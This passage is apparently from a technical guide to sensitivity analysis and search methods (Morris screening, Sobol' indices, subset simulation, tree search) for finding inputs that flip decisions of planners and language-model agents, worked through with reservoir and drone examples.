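With ten factors, the ball is about 9,000 times the size of the certified region, so being inside the ball doesn't guarantee that the decision stays the same. But the certified region covers only what the tester can prove from the decisions alone, and the full region without flips may be much larger. The certified share also shrinks more slowly as factors are added if the tester separates goals from facts. The reservoir has four uncertain weights, so if its system used a weighted sum, nine runs with the facts fixed would certify 1/24 of the space of weights, or about 4%.

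### The 100 percent rule

Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the objective and constraints are all linear, has a rule based on the same geometry. The coefficients of the objective, such as the profit on each product, correspond to the weights. Jensen and Bard's textbook supplement, *Sensitivity Analysis*, shows how to calculate how far one coefficient can move alone before the solution changes. In one of their examples, a coefficient can rise by 0.1 or fall by 0.2. When k coefficients vary together, the range becomes a k-dimensional polyhedron, which is much harder to describe.

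The 100 percent rule gives a simple region inside that polyhedron. The tester divides each change by the largest change allowed for that coefficient alone, then adds up the fractions. If the total is at most one, the current solution remains optimal, as the entry *Hundred Percent Rule* (2013) in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science explains. The rule holds because the polyhedron is convex and any such combination of changes is a weighted average of the nominal case and the points where each coefficient alone reaches its limit.

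For example, if only one weight changes, the drone's weight on safety can rise by 0.2 before the decision flips, or its weight on speed can fall by 0.2. Raising the weight on safety by 0.1 uses 50% of its allowance, and cutting the weight on speed by 0.08 uses 40%. The total is 90%, and the drone still flies direct with a margin of 0.01. Cutting the weight on speed by 0.12 instead brings the total to 110% and the margin to −0.01, which flips the decision.

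Rule A also fits. Each factor would have to reach 4.5 to flip the decision alone, so moving a factor to 1 uses 22% of its allowance. Moving four factors to 1 uses 89% in total, and moving five uses 111%. If a factor's range stops at 1, the tester can't set it to 4.5 but can work out that limit from the margins.

The rule guarantees that the decision won't flip if the total is up to 100%, but a higher total doesn't always mean a flip. If raising one weight helps one alternative and raising another weight helps a different alternative, the two changes may partly cancel out, and the original choice can remain the best even when both changes are made in full.

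A tester who wants a single percentage for all the factors can use tolerance analysis. *Tolerance Sensitivity Analysis* (Wendell and Chen, 2010) reviews this method, which finds the largest percentage by which every coefficient can vary, simultaneously and independently, without changing the solution. In the paper's example with four coefficients, the limit is 8.47%. Changing one coefficient at a time makes the same solution look much more robust, because no change below 16.7% alters it. The smallest change that does is a fall in one coefficient from 12 to 10.

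If this coefficient is known to be exactly 12, the joint limit for the others rises to 17.24%, so a tolerance analysis can also show which uncertainty is worth resolving. Researchers have extended the method to the weights in problems with several objectives. According to Wendell and Chen, its main weakness is that the limit is often zero or close to it in moderate or large problems, because several solutions are nearly as good as the best one.

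### Where the guarantee fails

These guarantees require a linear margin, and multiplying an uncertain weight by an uncertain outcome breaks that condition. Consider the drone again, with a nominal weight on safety of 0.4 and a safety score of 0.3 for the direct route:

| Change | Weight on safety | Direct route's safety score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 0.59 | 0.30 | +0.005 |
| Gusts alone | 0.40 | 0.06 | +0.004 |
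| Half of each | 0.495 | 0.18 | −0.007 |

Neither change alone flips the decision, but making half of each change together does. The combined setting lies halfway between two settings where the drone flies direct, and it uses only 95.5% of the allowances. If both factors were weights, the decision could not flip there.

Varying only the facts doesn't always restore the guarantee. With fixed weights, the margin is linear in a single probability, because the outcomes are expected values. But it may not be linear in a physical quantity such as the height of a river, which may do no damage until it tops the flood wall and a great deal afterwards. It is therefore safest to fix the facts and vary the weights, then repeat this from starting points with different facts.

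Nobody has shown that a language-model agent decides by adding up weighted scores, so a run in which the decision doesn't flip is evidence only about the exact goals and facts used in that run. If a goal is changed in words, such as by an instruction to treat flood protection as "somewhat more important" than irrigation, it may be unclear which instructions lie between that one and the original. Even with numerical weights in the prompt, an agent could hold back water at weights of 40 and 60 and release it at 50.

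An edit that doesn't flip the decision may also have had no influence on the agent, as often happened in the customer-service experiment by Li and colleagues. If two edits don't flip the decision, the agent may have ignored both, so these results are weak evidence about a third edit that it takes into account.

A planner can lose the guarantee even when only goal weights vary, as Rule B shows. The system holds water when factors 1 and 2 are at 1 and −0.5, and also when they are at 0.5 and −1, but it releases the water halfway between, at 0.75 and −0.75. This flip lies outside the region that the 21 runs would certify for a linear system. If the thresholds were 0.4 and −0.4 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, some flips would lie inside that region, and all 21 runs would still return "hold". Before relying on convexity, the tester should check the planner's code for fallback routines and other special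 cases.

### How common the method is

To find out how modellers test their models in practice, Saltelli and colleagues searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords. They took the 20 most cited articles in each of 19 subject areas. After removing duplicates and 44 articles that contained no relevant analysis, they had 280 left. Of these, 34% changed one factor at a time and 41% used a global method, which explores the whole input space. The other 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis.

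The abstract instead reports that 42% of highly cited papers fail to explore the space properly. The article doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure matches a table that breaks the results down by subject, in which 215 of the 512 analyses classified as one-at-a-time or global are one-at-a-time. If that is the source, the 42% leaves out papers with unclear methods and counts a paper once for every subject area it belongs to. The 34% is easier to interpret because it counts each paper once.

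Some of these papers may not be wrong, since Saltelli and colleagues accept that changing one factor at a time is adequate for a linear model. Only 7% of the papers clearly used a linear model, 61% used a nonlinear one, and the rest were unclear. Even counting every unclear case as linear, the team judged the methods inadequate in more than 20% of papers. Their highest estimate was 65%.

In Saltelli's 2016 article, the estimated share of faulty analyses was much higher, at 96%. That estimate came from searching papers for the names of known global techniques. According to the later review, this approach is rougher and misses papers that use a simple global method without naming it. It also counts papers that use the term "sensitivity analysis" for something else.

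The review covers mathematical models in science and engineering, so it doesn't show how often people test AI agents this way. Its standard for the papers is how well they measure uncertainty in a model's output, which is harder than finding the value at which one factor flips a decision. A paper that falls short of that standard could still report correct single-factor thresholds, but it would be a mistake to treat them as limits that hold when other factors also change.

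## Fixed chains of changes from many starting points

Changing one factor at a time from the nominal case shows each factor's effect there, but not its effect from other starting settings. *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) describes a remedy, in which the tester repeats these changes from many random starting settings and looks at how much each factor's effect varies between them. The method doesn't assume that only a few factors matter, or that raising a factor always moves the output in the same direction. The tester plans every setting in advance, so all the runs can take place in parallel.

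### Morris's method

1. Give every factor the same range, divide the range into a few levels, and run the system at a random starting setting.
2. Change one factor by a step of Δ and run the system again.
3. Divide the change in the output by Δ. The result is the factor's *elementary effect* at that setting.
4. Change each of the other factors once in the same way.
5. Repeat the whole procedure from new random settings until there are r starts.

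If the output is the margin M, the elementary effect of factor i at the setting x is

dᵢ(x) = [M(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − M(x)] ÷ Δ

where Δ is negative if the factor moves down. Each start takes k + 1 runs and gives one effect for each of the k factors, so the search takes r(k + 1) runs. According to Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, r is typically between 10 and 50. Ten starts on the reservoir would take 110 runs.

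The tester then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each factor's effects. For the drone, raising the weight on safety by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.05 in calm air and by 0.07 in gusts. The elementary effects are −0.5 and −0.7, with a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard deviation is above zero because the weight's effect depends on the wind.

A large spread can also come from curvature, where a factor's effect depends on its own starting value. For example, raising a river's level matters much more near the top of the flood wall than far below it, whatever the other factors are. The spread alone can't distinguish curvature from an interaction. Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) note this limit in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, in their study of Pulse, a simulator of the human body. They varied seven inputs from 20 starting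 points, for eight combinations of sex and severity of lung disease, and ranked the inputs by their influence on each output. Of the 144 top-three places in these rankings, 23 went to inputs whose spread was clearly above 0.6 times their average effect.

Averaging can hide an influential factor. Suppose a higher forecast inflow lowers the margin by 0.3 from half of the starting points and raises it by 0.3 from the rest. The mean effect is zero, although the factor could flip a close decision. Campolongo and colleagues therefore average the absolute values, which gives 0.3. They tried both averages on a test function with 12 inputs. The ordinary mean was zero for most inputs because positive and negative effects cancelled, but the mean absolute effect ranked the inputs well after only 130 runs. The ordinary mean is still worth calculating because it shows the direction of an effect and takes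 no extra runs.

The larger test used a chemistry model with 56 uncertain inputs and identified the 14 least influential in 570 runs. A separate analysis then found that those 14 together accounted for less than 1% of the variance in each of the model's five outputs.

Taking absolute values also lets the tester change several factors together, since it no longer matters if some go up and others go down. For the reservoir, a tester could change all four goal factors at once and then all six world-state factors, which takes three runs per start instead of 11. That would show whether the goals or the facts have more influence, but it wouldn't identify which individual goals or facts are responsible.

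Failed runs can distort the results, because each effect needs two usable runs. Nanini and colleagues excluded runs that crashed, gave implausible values or did not settle. The median top-three result then used 7 of the 20 possible comparisons, and nine results used only one, so their spread was automatically zero. In three of the eight patient groups, the exclusions left no comparisons for the oxygen setting. When the team relaxed its exclusion rule, that setting had the most influence on blood oxygen in all three groups. An AI agent that times out could leave similar gaps, so the tester should report how many comparisons each average uses.

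### Radial and strict structures

The changes from one start can follow either of two structures. In a *radial* structure, the tester makes every change from the same starting setting, as in ordinary one-at-a-time testing. In a *strict* structure, each change builds on the previous one, which makes it a chain. With three factors that each move from low to high, the two structures visit these settings:

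| Run | Radial | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Start | low, low, low | low, low, low |
| Change factor 1 | high, low, low | high, low, low |
| Change factor 2 | low, high, low | high, high, low |
| Change factor 3 | low, low, high | high, high, high |

The radial design and the strict chain both take four runs and give one effect per factor. If the eight combinations are the corners of a cube, the radial runs cover one corner and its three neighbours, while the strict chain follows the edges to the opposite corner. The chain measures the effect of factor 3 with the other two factors changed.

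Morris's original plan uses strict chains with the factors in random order. Random starts can leave large parts of the space untested, so Campolongo and colleagues generate 500 to 1,000 possible chains and keep the ones that lie farthest apart. In *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, Yu and Joseph (2026) object that this pushes the settings towards the edges of the space and leaves gaps in the middle.

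With either structure, a change can produce an impossible combination. *One-at-a-Time Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments* (Sun, Santner and Dean) extends these designs to spaces that exclude some combinations.

### Total Sobol' indices

The total Sobol' index measures how much of the variation in the output involves a particular factor, either alone or through interactions. To define it, fix every other factor at random values, let factor i vary over its range, and take the variance of the output. Then average that variance over all the values the other factors could have, and divide by the output's overall variance:

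Tᵢ = E[Var(M | all factors except i)] ÷ Var(M)

E stands for the average. An index of zero means that the factor makes essentially no difference anywhere in its range.

The usual estimator compares pairs of runs that differ in one factor, just as Morris's method does. Write xⱼ for the jth starting setting and xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ for the same setting with factor i changed:

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2r) × Σⱼ [M(xⱼ) − M(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)]² ÷ Var(M)

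The 2 is there because the squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is, on average, twice its variance. The formula is Jansen's. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022) tested eight such formulas in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, randomly varying the test function, the number of inputs and the number of runs. Jansen's was among the most accurate.

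Morris's method averages the absolute effects of changing an input by a fixed step, while the total index is based on the squared effects of giving the input a random new value. The two measures usually agree. On a test function with 20 inputs, Campolongo and colleagues found that mean absolute effects from 210 runs were roughly proportional to total indices from 21,504 runs.

Under Rule A, each factor contributes a tenth of the variance in the margin, so every total index is 0.1. Under Rule B, the total index is 0.8 for factors 1 and 2 and zero for the rest. These add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both factors. Factor 1 accounts for only 0.2 of the variance on its own, and the gap between 0.2 and 0.8 shows that it interacts with at least one other factor. Unlike the spread of elementary effects, this gap can't come from curvature. However, the total index doesn't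 identify which factor it interacts with.

Estimating sensitivity indices precisely takes many more runs than roughly ranking the inputs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) estimated these indices for a model of material strength with ten inputs, and the estimates still had relatively large uncertainty after nearly 1,000 direct runs of the model.

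### MOFAT, SOFT and A-SOFT designs

Since the two methods use the same comparisons, a better choice of starting settings and changes can improve both. MOFAT (maximum one-factor-at-a-time) designs make the changes as large as possible, so that an influential factor is more likely to show an effect, but they leave gaps in the space. Yu and Joseph's SOFT designs, short for space-filling one-factor-at-a-time, keep the large changes and reduce the gaps. In outline, the construction works like this:

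1. For r starts, give each factor 2r evenly spaced levels.
2. Pair each level with the one r levels away, about half the range, so that every change has the same size.
3. Choose starting settings that spread each factor's values evenly over its range, known as a Latin hypercube design.
4. Swap values between the starting settings, and keep a swap only if it improves coverage. Yu and Joseph measure coverage by how badly a statistical model could mispredict the output at the least well-covered setting.

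For strict chains, the order of the changes also matters. Ten factors have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the algorithm adds one factor at a time to whichever end of the chain gives better coverage instead of trying every order.

To test screening, Yu and Joseph took a standard function with eight inputs and added 12 with only a weak influence. Every design had 168 runs, so the MOFAT and SOFT designs had eight starting points with 21 runs each. A factor counted as negligible if its share of the summed total indices was below 0.001. Over 30 repetitions, MOFAT and both versions of SOFT put the negligible factors below that threshold most of the time. Two ordinary space-filling designs left many weak factors above it and substantially underestimated the index of the first factor.

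The ordinary designs change every factor at once and contain no one-factor comparisons, so Yu and Joseph had to estimate the indices from a statistical model fitted to those runs. Part of the difference may come from the model they chose, and a better one might screen more accurately.

The designs ranked differently when the task was to predict the output at untested settings. On the Levy function, a standard test problem, SOFT was more accurate than the other designs with both 8 and 20 factors. On the Ackley function, the radial version of SOFT was the most accurate with 8 factors and 72 runs. After the team added 12 factors that had almost no effect and raised the budget to 168 runs, the ordinary space-filling designs did better.

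The extra runs explain this reversal. SOFT used 96 of its 168 runs to change factors that barely mattered, so it still had only 72 distinct settings of the eight active factors, compared with 168 for the ordinary designs. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes a similar trade-off: reusing values reduces the computation needed for comparisons but explores less of the space. The Ackley function has a wide, fairly flat outer region and a sharp dip in the middle, so finding its shape is much like searching for a small flip region.

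Yu and Joseph's compromise, A-SOFT (augmented SOFT), uses about half of the budget for a SOFT design and the rest for settings that fill the remaining gaps. It screens less accurately than SOFT because it makes fewer comparisons. On the 20-factor Ackley function, it predicted better than SOFT and was competitive with the ordinary designs. With eight factors, the extra settings made its predictions worse. Yu and Joseph conclude that A-SOFT is better than both alternatives, but their Ackley results don't fully support this.

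Many factors in an AI system are choices between categories, such as which driving style a prompt asks for. Version 2.0 of the software described in *Maximum One-Factor-at-a-Time Designs* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can build MOFAT designs that include such factors, and SOFT and A-SOFT designs for numerical factors.

### The reservoir with the margin visible

Under Rule A, every elementary effect is −0.2, whichever factor changes and wherever the chain starts. One chain of 11 runs measures all ten effects. Further chains from other starts give the same values, so the spread is zero. The tester can then predict the margin at the worst corner, where all ten factors are at 1:

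M = 0.9 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.1

One more run confirms the prediction and the flip. The margins from one-at-a-time testing give the same prediction only if each change has the same effect from other starting points. Running the chain from additional starting points checks that assumption.

Rule B is harder. Suppose each factor has four levels (−1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1) and the step is two-thirds of the range, so that −1 pairs with 1/3 and −1/3 pairs with 1. Factor 1 affects the margin only if its pair includes 1 (a 1 in 2 chance) and factor 2 is at −1 when factor 1 changes (a 1 in 4 chance). Each chain therefore has a 1 in 8 chance of showing an effect for factor 1. After ten chains and 110 runs, factor 1 still has a 26% chance of appearing to do nothing, and so does factor 2.

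Over many chains, the spread of effects for factors 1 and 2 is about 2.6 times the mean absolute effect, while the other eight factors show no effect. Raising factor 2 can also make the system hold the water when an engineer would expect the opposite, which is suspicious.

Smaller steps would make these effects harder to find. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues warn in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* that analysts often overlook step size, although it can change the results profoundly. If factor 1 moved up by only 0.2 from a random value, the chance of seeing its effect would fall from 1 in 8 to 1 in 36.

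### When only the decision is visible

If the tester sees only "hold" or "release", there is no margin to extrapolate, and the search has to land in the flip region. The table gives the chance that 110 runs include at least one flip, using the same four levels:

| Search | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten radial starts | 66% | 87% |
| Ten strict chains | 87% | 87% |
| Four strict chains and 66 random settings | 95% | 99% |
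| 110 random settings | 97% | 99.9% |

Under Rule A, about 3% of the settings are flips, and both structures include an average of 3.5 of them. In the radial structure, the flips are clustered because every setting stays within one change of its start. A strict chain moves farther from its start, so more of the chains include a flip.

Under Rule B, the structures do equally well. The 11 settings in each include only three different pairs of values for factors 1 and 2, so ten starts test only 30 pairs. SOFT had the same problem with the Ackley function. A tester who only wants to know whether a flip exists would do better with random settings, because each run tries new values of all ten factors. Combining chains with random settings, as A-SOFT does more carefully, keeps most of that advantage and still gives some one-factor comparisons.

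Those comparisons are much less useful without the margin. Under Rule A, a tester who runs 100 of them would see the decision change in only about four. Each factor has roughly a two-thirds chance of showing no effect, even though all ten matter equally. Dropping the factors with no measured effect would therefore remove six or seven of the ten on average.

With a language-model agent, the share of "release" answers can again replace the margin, but at 21 runs per setting, ten chains would take 2,310 runs. If the agent is evenly split, random variation gives the difference between two such shares a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, even when the edit has no influence. Averaging absolute differences prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling, so an edit with no influence would appear to have an effect of about 12 points. The tester can measure this false effect by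 including a factor that should not matter, such as the calendar date that Järviniemi and colleagues varied. The tester can then treat any factor with a similar mean absolute effect as unproven.

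## Chains that follow the results

In an *adaptive chain*, unlike a fixed one, the tester uses each result to help choose the next setting, and so can keep changing the setting in a direction that has already lowered the margin. The runs within a chain must therefore happen one after another, but several chains can run in parallel.

### Greedy search

In greedy search, the tester changes one factor, keeps the change if the margin falls and undoes it otherwise, then moves on to the next factor. Successful changes accumulate, unlike in one-at-a-time testing.

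Under Rule A, the nominal run gives a margin of 0.9. Moving factor 1 to 1 lowers the margin to 0.7, so the tester keeps the change. Moving factors 2 to 5 in turn lowers it to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, so the system releases the water on the sixth run. If the tester tries the wrong end of every range first, each factor takes two runs and the flip comes on the eleventh. One-at-a-time testing of the same system took 21 runs and found no flip.

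A more thorough version tries every available change before keeping the best one. Under Rule A this takes about 70 runs and gains nothing, because all ten factors have the same effect. This version is more useful when a few factors matter much more than the others.

Greedy search shows that a flip exists, but the flip it finds may not be the nearest one. The setting with five factors at 1 is about 2.2 from the nominal case, while the nearest flip under Rule A is 1.4 away.

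Under Rule B, no single change moves the margin from 0.9, so the greedy search keeps none of them and stops after 21 runs, the same 21 as in one-at-a-time testing. Testing 21 random settings would work better, with a 74% chance of including a flip, because the flip region fills 1/16 of the space. Starting the greedy search from a random setting also helps. If factor 1 or factor 2 is already past its threshold, changing the other one flips the decision, so a single pass has a 44% chance of success.

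### Accepting some worse steps

Greedy search can also get stuck in a *local trap*, a setting where any one change raises the margin even though other settings would flip the decision. Suppose a search on another reservoir system has reached a margin of 0.5. Wetter soil raises the margin to 0.6 and lower demand raises it to 0.7, but the two changes together bring it to −0.2. Greedy search undoes each change before trying the other, so it never tests the pair.

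Random-walk sampling can escape because it sometimes keeps a worse step. Under the usual rule, the tester keeps every change that lowers the margin, and keeps a change that raises it by d with probability

e^(−d/T)

where T controls how readily the search accepts worse steps. If T is 0.2, the search keeps the wetter soil 61% of the time, and lowering the demand then flips the decision. A very low T makes the search behave like greedy search, and a very high T makes it ignore the margin. Simulated annealing starts with a high T and gradually lowers it.

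None of this helps under Rule B, where the margin is the same everywhere outside the flip region and the walk accepts every step there. If each step gives one randomly chosen factor a new random value, the walk takes an average of 120 steps to get from the nominal case to a flip. Drawing independent random settings takes an average of 16 draws, because each draw gives factors 1 and 2 new values, while four in five steps of the walk change neither. If there were 100 factors and only two mattered, the walk would take 1,200 steps, while random settings would still take 16 draws.

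### Reaching a rare flip in stages

Subset simulation uses random walks to estimate the size of a small flip region. *A subset multicanonical Monte Carlo method for simulating rare failure events* (2016) credits the method to Au and Beck, and explains that plain random sampling can require too much computation to be practical when failures are as rare as one in ten billion.

The tester sets a series of falling thresholds for the margin, b₁ > b₂ > … > bₘ = 0. Let Fᵢ be the set of settings with a margin of bᵢ or less. Each set contains the next, and the last one is the flip region, so

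P(flip) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the share of the settings in F₁ that also lie in F₂. A tiny probability becomes a product of larger ones, which take far fewer runs to estimate. According to *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021), testers usually choose thresholds that make these shares equal. The algorithm in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) picks each threshold during the search, from the results of the latest batch of runs.

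Take Rule A, with every factor equally likely to have any value in its range. About 0.6% of settings are flips. (The share was 3% with the four levels used earlier, because half of those values are at the ends of the range.) With two thresholds, the search works like this:

1. Run 500 random settings and keep the 50 with the lowest margins. This puts the first threshold at about 0.43, and P(F₁) is 0.1.
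2. Start a random walk from each of the 50. Make a small change and accept it if the margin stays at or below 0.43. Otherwise, count the old setting again. Continue until there are 500 settings below the threshold.
3. Count the flips among these 500. They should make up about 6%, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006.

Plain sampling with 1,000 runs would find about six flips, so its estimate of the flip rate would have a typical error of 40% from chance alone. The advantage of subset simulation grows as flips become rarer. For a one-in-a-million flip, six stages with shares of 0.1 would take about 3,000 runs, while plain sampling would need a million runs to find one flip on average.

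The settings in a walk resemble their neighbours, so 500 of them contain less information than 500 independent ones. *Imprecise Subset Simulation* warns that the method's accuracy can depend strongly on how well the walk produces independent samples. The margin also has to fall gradually for the method to help. Rule B has no settings with a margin between 0.9 and a flip, so the method has no intermediate thresholds to use and is no better than random sampling.

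### When the margin is hidden

All of these searches use the margin measured after each run. With a language-model agent, the share of rival answers over repeated runs can again replace the margin, and the search then tries to raise that share instead of lowering the margin.

The number of runs a tester needs depends on how close the decision is. Suppose an agent follows Rule A with some randomness, so that the share of "release" answers is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(M/0.2)). The last column below shows how many runs are needed at each of two neighbouring settings for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them, at the usual 5% significance level.

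| Factors moved to 1 | Margin | "Release" answers | Runs per setting to detect the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1% | 920 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3% | 360 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8% | 150 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 18% | 80 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 38% | 60 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 62% | |

The greedy search took six runs when the margin was visible, but would now take about 2,500. Most of those runs would go to the first two settings, where the agent almost always answers "hold". With only five runs per setting, the tester would usually see no change in the first few steps and could mistake Rule A for Rule B.

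The tester can reduce the work by changing three or four factors together at first, until some rival answers appear, or by starting the chain from an earlier setting where the answers were already split. Repeating a run doesn't help with a planner that always gives the same answer to the same input, because the share of rival answers is then either 0% or 100%.

### Tree search and adaptive stress testing

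Greedy search follows one sequence of changes, whereas tree search compares many sequences that share their first steps. The tree starts at the nominal case. Each branch is a change, and each node is the setting that the changes so far have produced. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) describes the four phases of a common version, Monte Carlo tree search:

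1. **Selection:** follow branches that have given good results or that the search has rarely tried.
2. **Expansion:** add a new node at the end of the path.
3. **Rollout:** continue from there with random changes until the sequence ends.
4. **Backpropagation:** use the result to update the record of every node on the path.

A common selection rule gives each branch the score

Q + C × √(ln N ÷ n)

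where Q is the branch's average result, n is the number of times the search has taken it, and N is the number of visits to the node where it starts. The constant C controls how much the search explores, and the reliability paper sets it to 1.4. Suppose the search has visited a node 20 times. A branch that it took 12 times with an average result of 0.5 scores 1.2, and a branch that it took 3 times with an average of 0.3 scores 1.7. The search tries the second branch next, even though its results have been worse so far.

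*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied tree search to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Lee and colleagues simulated encounters between two or three aircraft and searched for the most likely sequence of random disturbances that would end in a near collision. Earlier methods, some of which used simulated annealing, had looked for the failure with the lowest robustness score. Lee and colleagues wanted likely failures because a tester can nearly always force an unlikely one, for example by having an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. Their search corresponds to finding the nearest flip, if less likely sequences count as farther away.

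The method needs control of the simulator's random numbers but no access to its internal state. The team also extended the method to search two systems in parallel for cases where only one fails, and used this version to compare ACAS X with its predecessor.

Researchers have since used tree search on language models. *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds coherent but irrelevant text to questions and uses the model's behaviour to guide the search. The question and its correct answer stay the same, so a switch from a right answer to a wrong one is a fault.

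### A tree search on simulated drivers

Chakraborty and colleagues adapted this kind of stress testing to their language-model drivers. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they froze a highway scene at one moment and searched for changes that made the model's next action unpredictable. The nine possible changes were asking for a conservative or an aggressive driving style, hiding one of four types of sensor reading (position, speed, acceleration or lane), removing the worked examples, adding noise to the readings, and shuffling the details.

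There are two driving styles, and the examples, noise and shuffling can each be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Any of the four types of reading can be hidden as long as at least one remains, which gives 15 combinations of readings and 16 × 15 = 240 settings in total. Many sequences lead to the same setting. The paper gives a count of 17,320 sequences, but this includes some that hide all four types of reading, and there are 12,232 without them. The team stored the answers for each setting, so it didn't have to get them again when another sequence led to the same one.

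At each new setting, the model made five decisions, and the search received a reward if they varied more than at the previous setting. One measure of variation takes, for each action, the share of decisions that chose something else. It multiplies these shares together and rescales the product so that five different decisions score 1. A four-to-one split scores 0.49, and a three-to-two split scores 0.73.

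This score measures disagreement among the answers, which isn't the same as a flip. In one scene, all five answers were "accelerate" at one setting and "decelerate" at another, and both settings scored zero. A tester looking for flips should instead score each setting by the share of answers that differ from the nominal decision.

The same scene shows how much the effect of one change can depend on the others. Hiding the lane readings raised the score from 0 to 0.94 at one setting and lowered it from 0.87 to 0 at another. Some of this difference is probably chance, because these were among the largest score changes in the tree and each score came from only five answers. A model split evenly between two actions would still give five identical answers about 6% of the time.

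The team built trees for 20 scenes with each of three small open-weight models. The full trees were meant to cover the whole space, while two kinds of partial tree visited about 60 settings each. Shallow trees allowed up to five changes in a row and deep trees up to seven. The table gives the share of visited settings where the five answers included more than two different actions, for searches that used Shannon entropy, another measure of disagreement:

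| Tree | Llama | Dolphin | Qwen | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61% | 53% | 24% | 46% |
| Deep, about 60 settings | 64% | 54% | 18% | 45% |
| Shallow, about 60 settings | 61% | 51% | 27% | 47% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that partial trees search efficiently and match the full trees. But a random quarter of the settings would contain about 28 unstable ones out of 60 (46%) on average, and the partial trees found 26 to 28. If the search had steered towards unstable settings, their share should have been clearly higher than in the full trees. It was never more than 3 percentage points higher, and for Qwen the deep trees did worse.

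These results suggest that about 60 settings are enough to estimate how often a model becomes unstable across these scenes. They don't show whether the trees were good at finding the most unstable setting.

The January version, including its appendices, does not compare the trees with random search. A later version by Chakraborty and colleagues adds two random baselines for Qwen, one that draws from the 240 settings and one that builds a tree from random changes. In this comparison, tree search visits about 120 settings per scene, or half of the 240. Based on the January figures, a random half would contain about 28 of Qwen's 55 or so unstable settings, so tree search has to find clearly more than that to justify its use.

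A space of 240 settings is also small enough to test completely. The team estimated that running every setting five times in 20 scenes on a commercial model would cost $95 at September 2025 prices, or less than $5 per scene. Tree search is more useful in spaces too large to test completely.

### Many failures of a few kinds

In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) compared adaptive and random search, giving each 4,000 test executions. They tested two simulated self-driving controllers on a two-lane road, where a second car tried to cause a crash. A crash counted as valid only if the second car had kept a safe distance before its manoeuvre, so that the controller had time to react. They repeated each experiment at least ten times.

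An evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters its best test cases, found more valid crashes than random actions did. A second car that learned from its earlier attempts found still more. Dynasto uses 3,000 tests for this learning. In the other 1,000, it replays the manoeuvres that caused crashes while an evolutionary search varies starting conditions such as positions, lanes and speeds. It found 60% to 70% more valid crashes than learning alone.

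For each controller, about 200 distinct crashes fell into only about 12 patterns, such as changing lanes too close to another car. When the team chose the starting conditions at random instead, they found fewer crashes but only about 10% fewer patterns. The difference in patterns was not statistically significant, though with so few repetitions the team could have missed a small advantage over random choice.

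An adaptive search can keep finding the same kind of flip. Once a chain finds a flip, many nearby settings will also flip the decision, and later chains may follow the same slope back to them. The tester should therefore group similar flips before counting them. To look for other kinds, the tester can exclude the area around a known flip or start new chains far from it.

Dynasto's search over starting conditions had 11 parameters and involved only two cars. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked 21 practitioners at a car company about 17 studies of tests for self-driving systems. One study combined subset simulation with an adaptive random walk. The practitioners said that they already used similar techniques, but that a key limitation was the number of parameters, which is large even for simple driving scenarios. They found it unclear which parameters the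 studies had varied and how the search methods coped with so many. They also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods.

### Order and frequency

The flip that greedy search finds can depend on the order in which it tries the factors. Under Rule A, all ten factors count equally, so changing any of the 252 possible sets of five flips the decision, and the search finds whichever set it tries first. If the tester starts at the top of the list, that set is the four goal weights and the reservoir level, and a reader might wrongly conclude that goals matter more than facts. Repeating the search in a different order would reveal the mistake.

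Order can also affect the agent itself. If the tester makes all the changes in one conversation, earlier versions of the goals and facts stay in the agent's context and may influence its later decisions. Each run should therefore start in a new session that contains only the current setting.

Most adaptive searches can't measure how common flips are, because they concentrate on settings where flips are likely. For example, greedy search under Rule A can find one flip in six runs, a rate of 17%, although only 0.6% of settings are flips. Subset simulation avoids this overestimate by multiplying the shares from each stage.

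Importance sampling weights the results to correct for how often the search draws each setting. If the search draws a setting four times as often as it would occur under the distribution the tester cares about, a flip there counts as a quarter of a flip. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* applies this to systems that act over many steps, and adapts the sampling of disturbances to the simulation's current state. To calculate the weights, the tester has to know how likely the search was to draw each setting. Greedy search and ordinary tree search don't normally record these probabilities.

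## Spreading test points over the whole space

An adaptive chain needs a signal to follow, and its results usually don't show how common flips are. In a space-filling design, the tester chooses all the settings in advance and spreads them over the whole space, so the search doesn't depend on a signal and the runs can happen in parallel. This works even if the tester sees only the decision and not the margin. The simplest way to spread the settings is plain random sampling, which leaves gaps and clusters but lets the tester calculate the exact chance of finding a flip.

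### The chance that random settings include a flip

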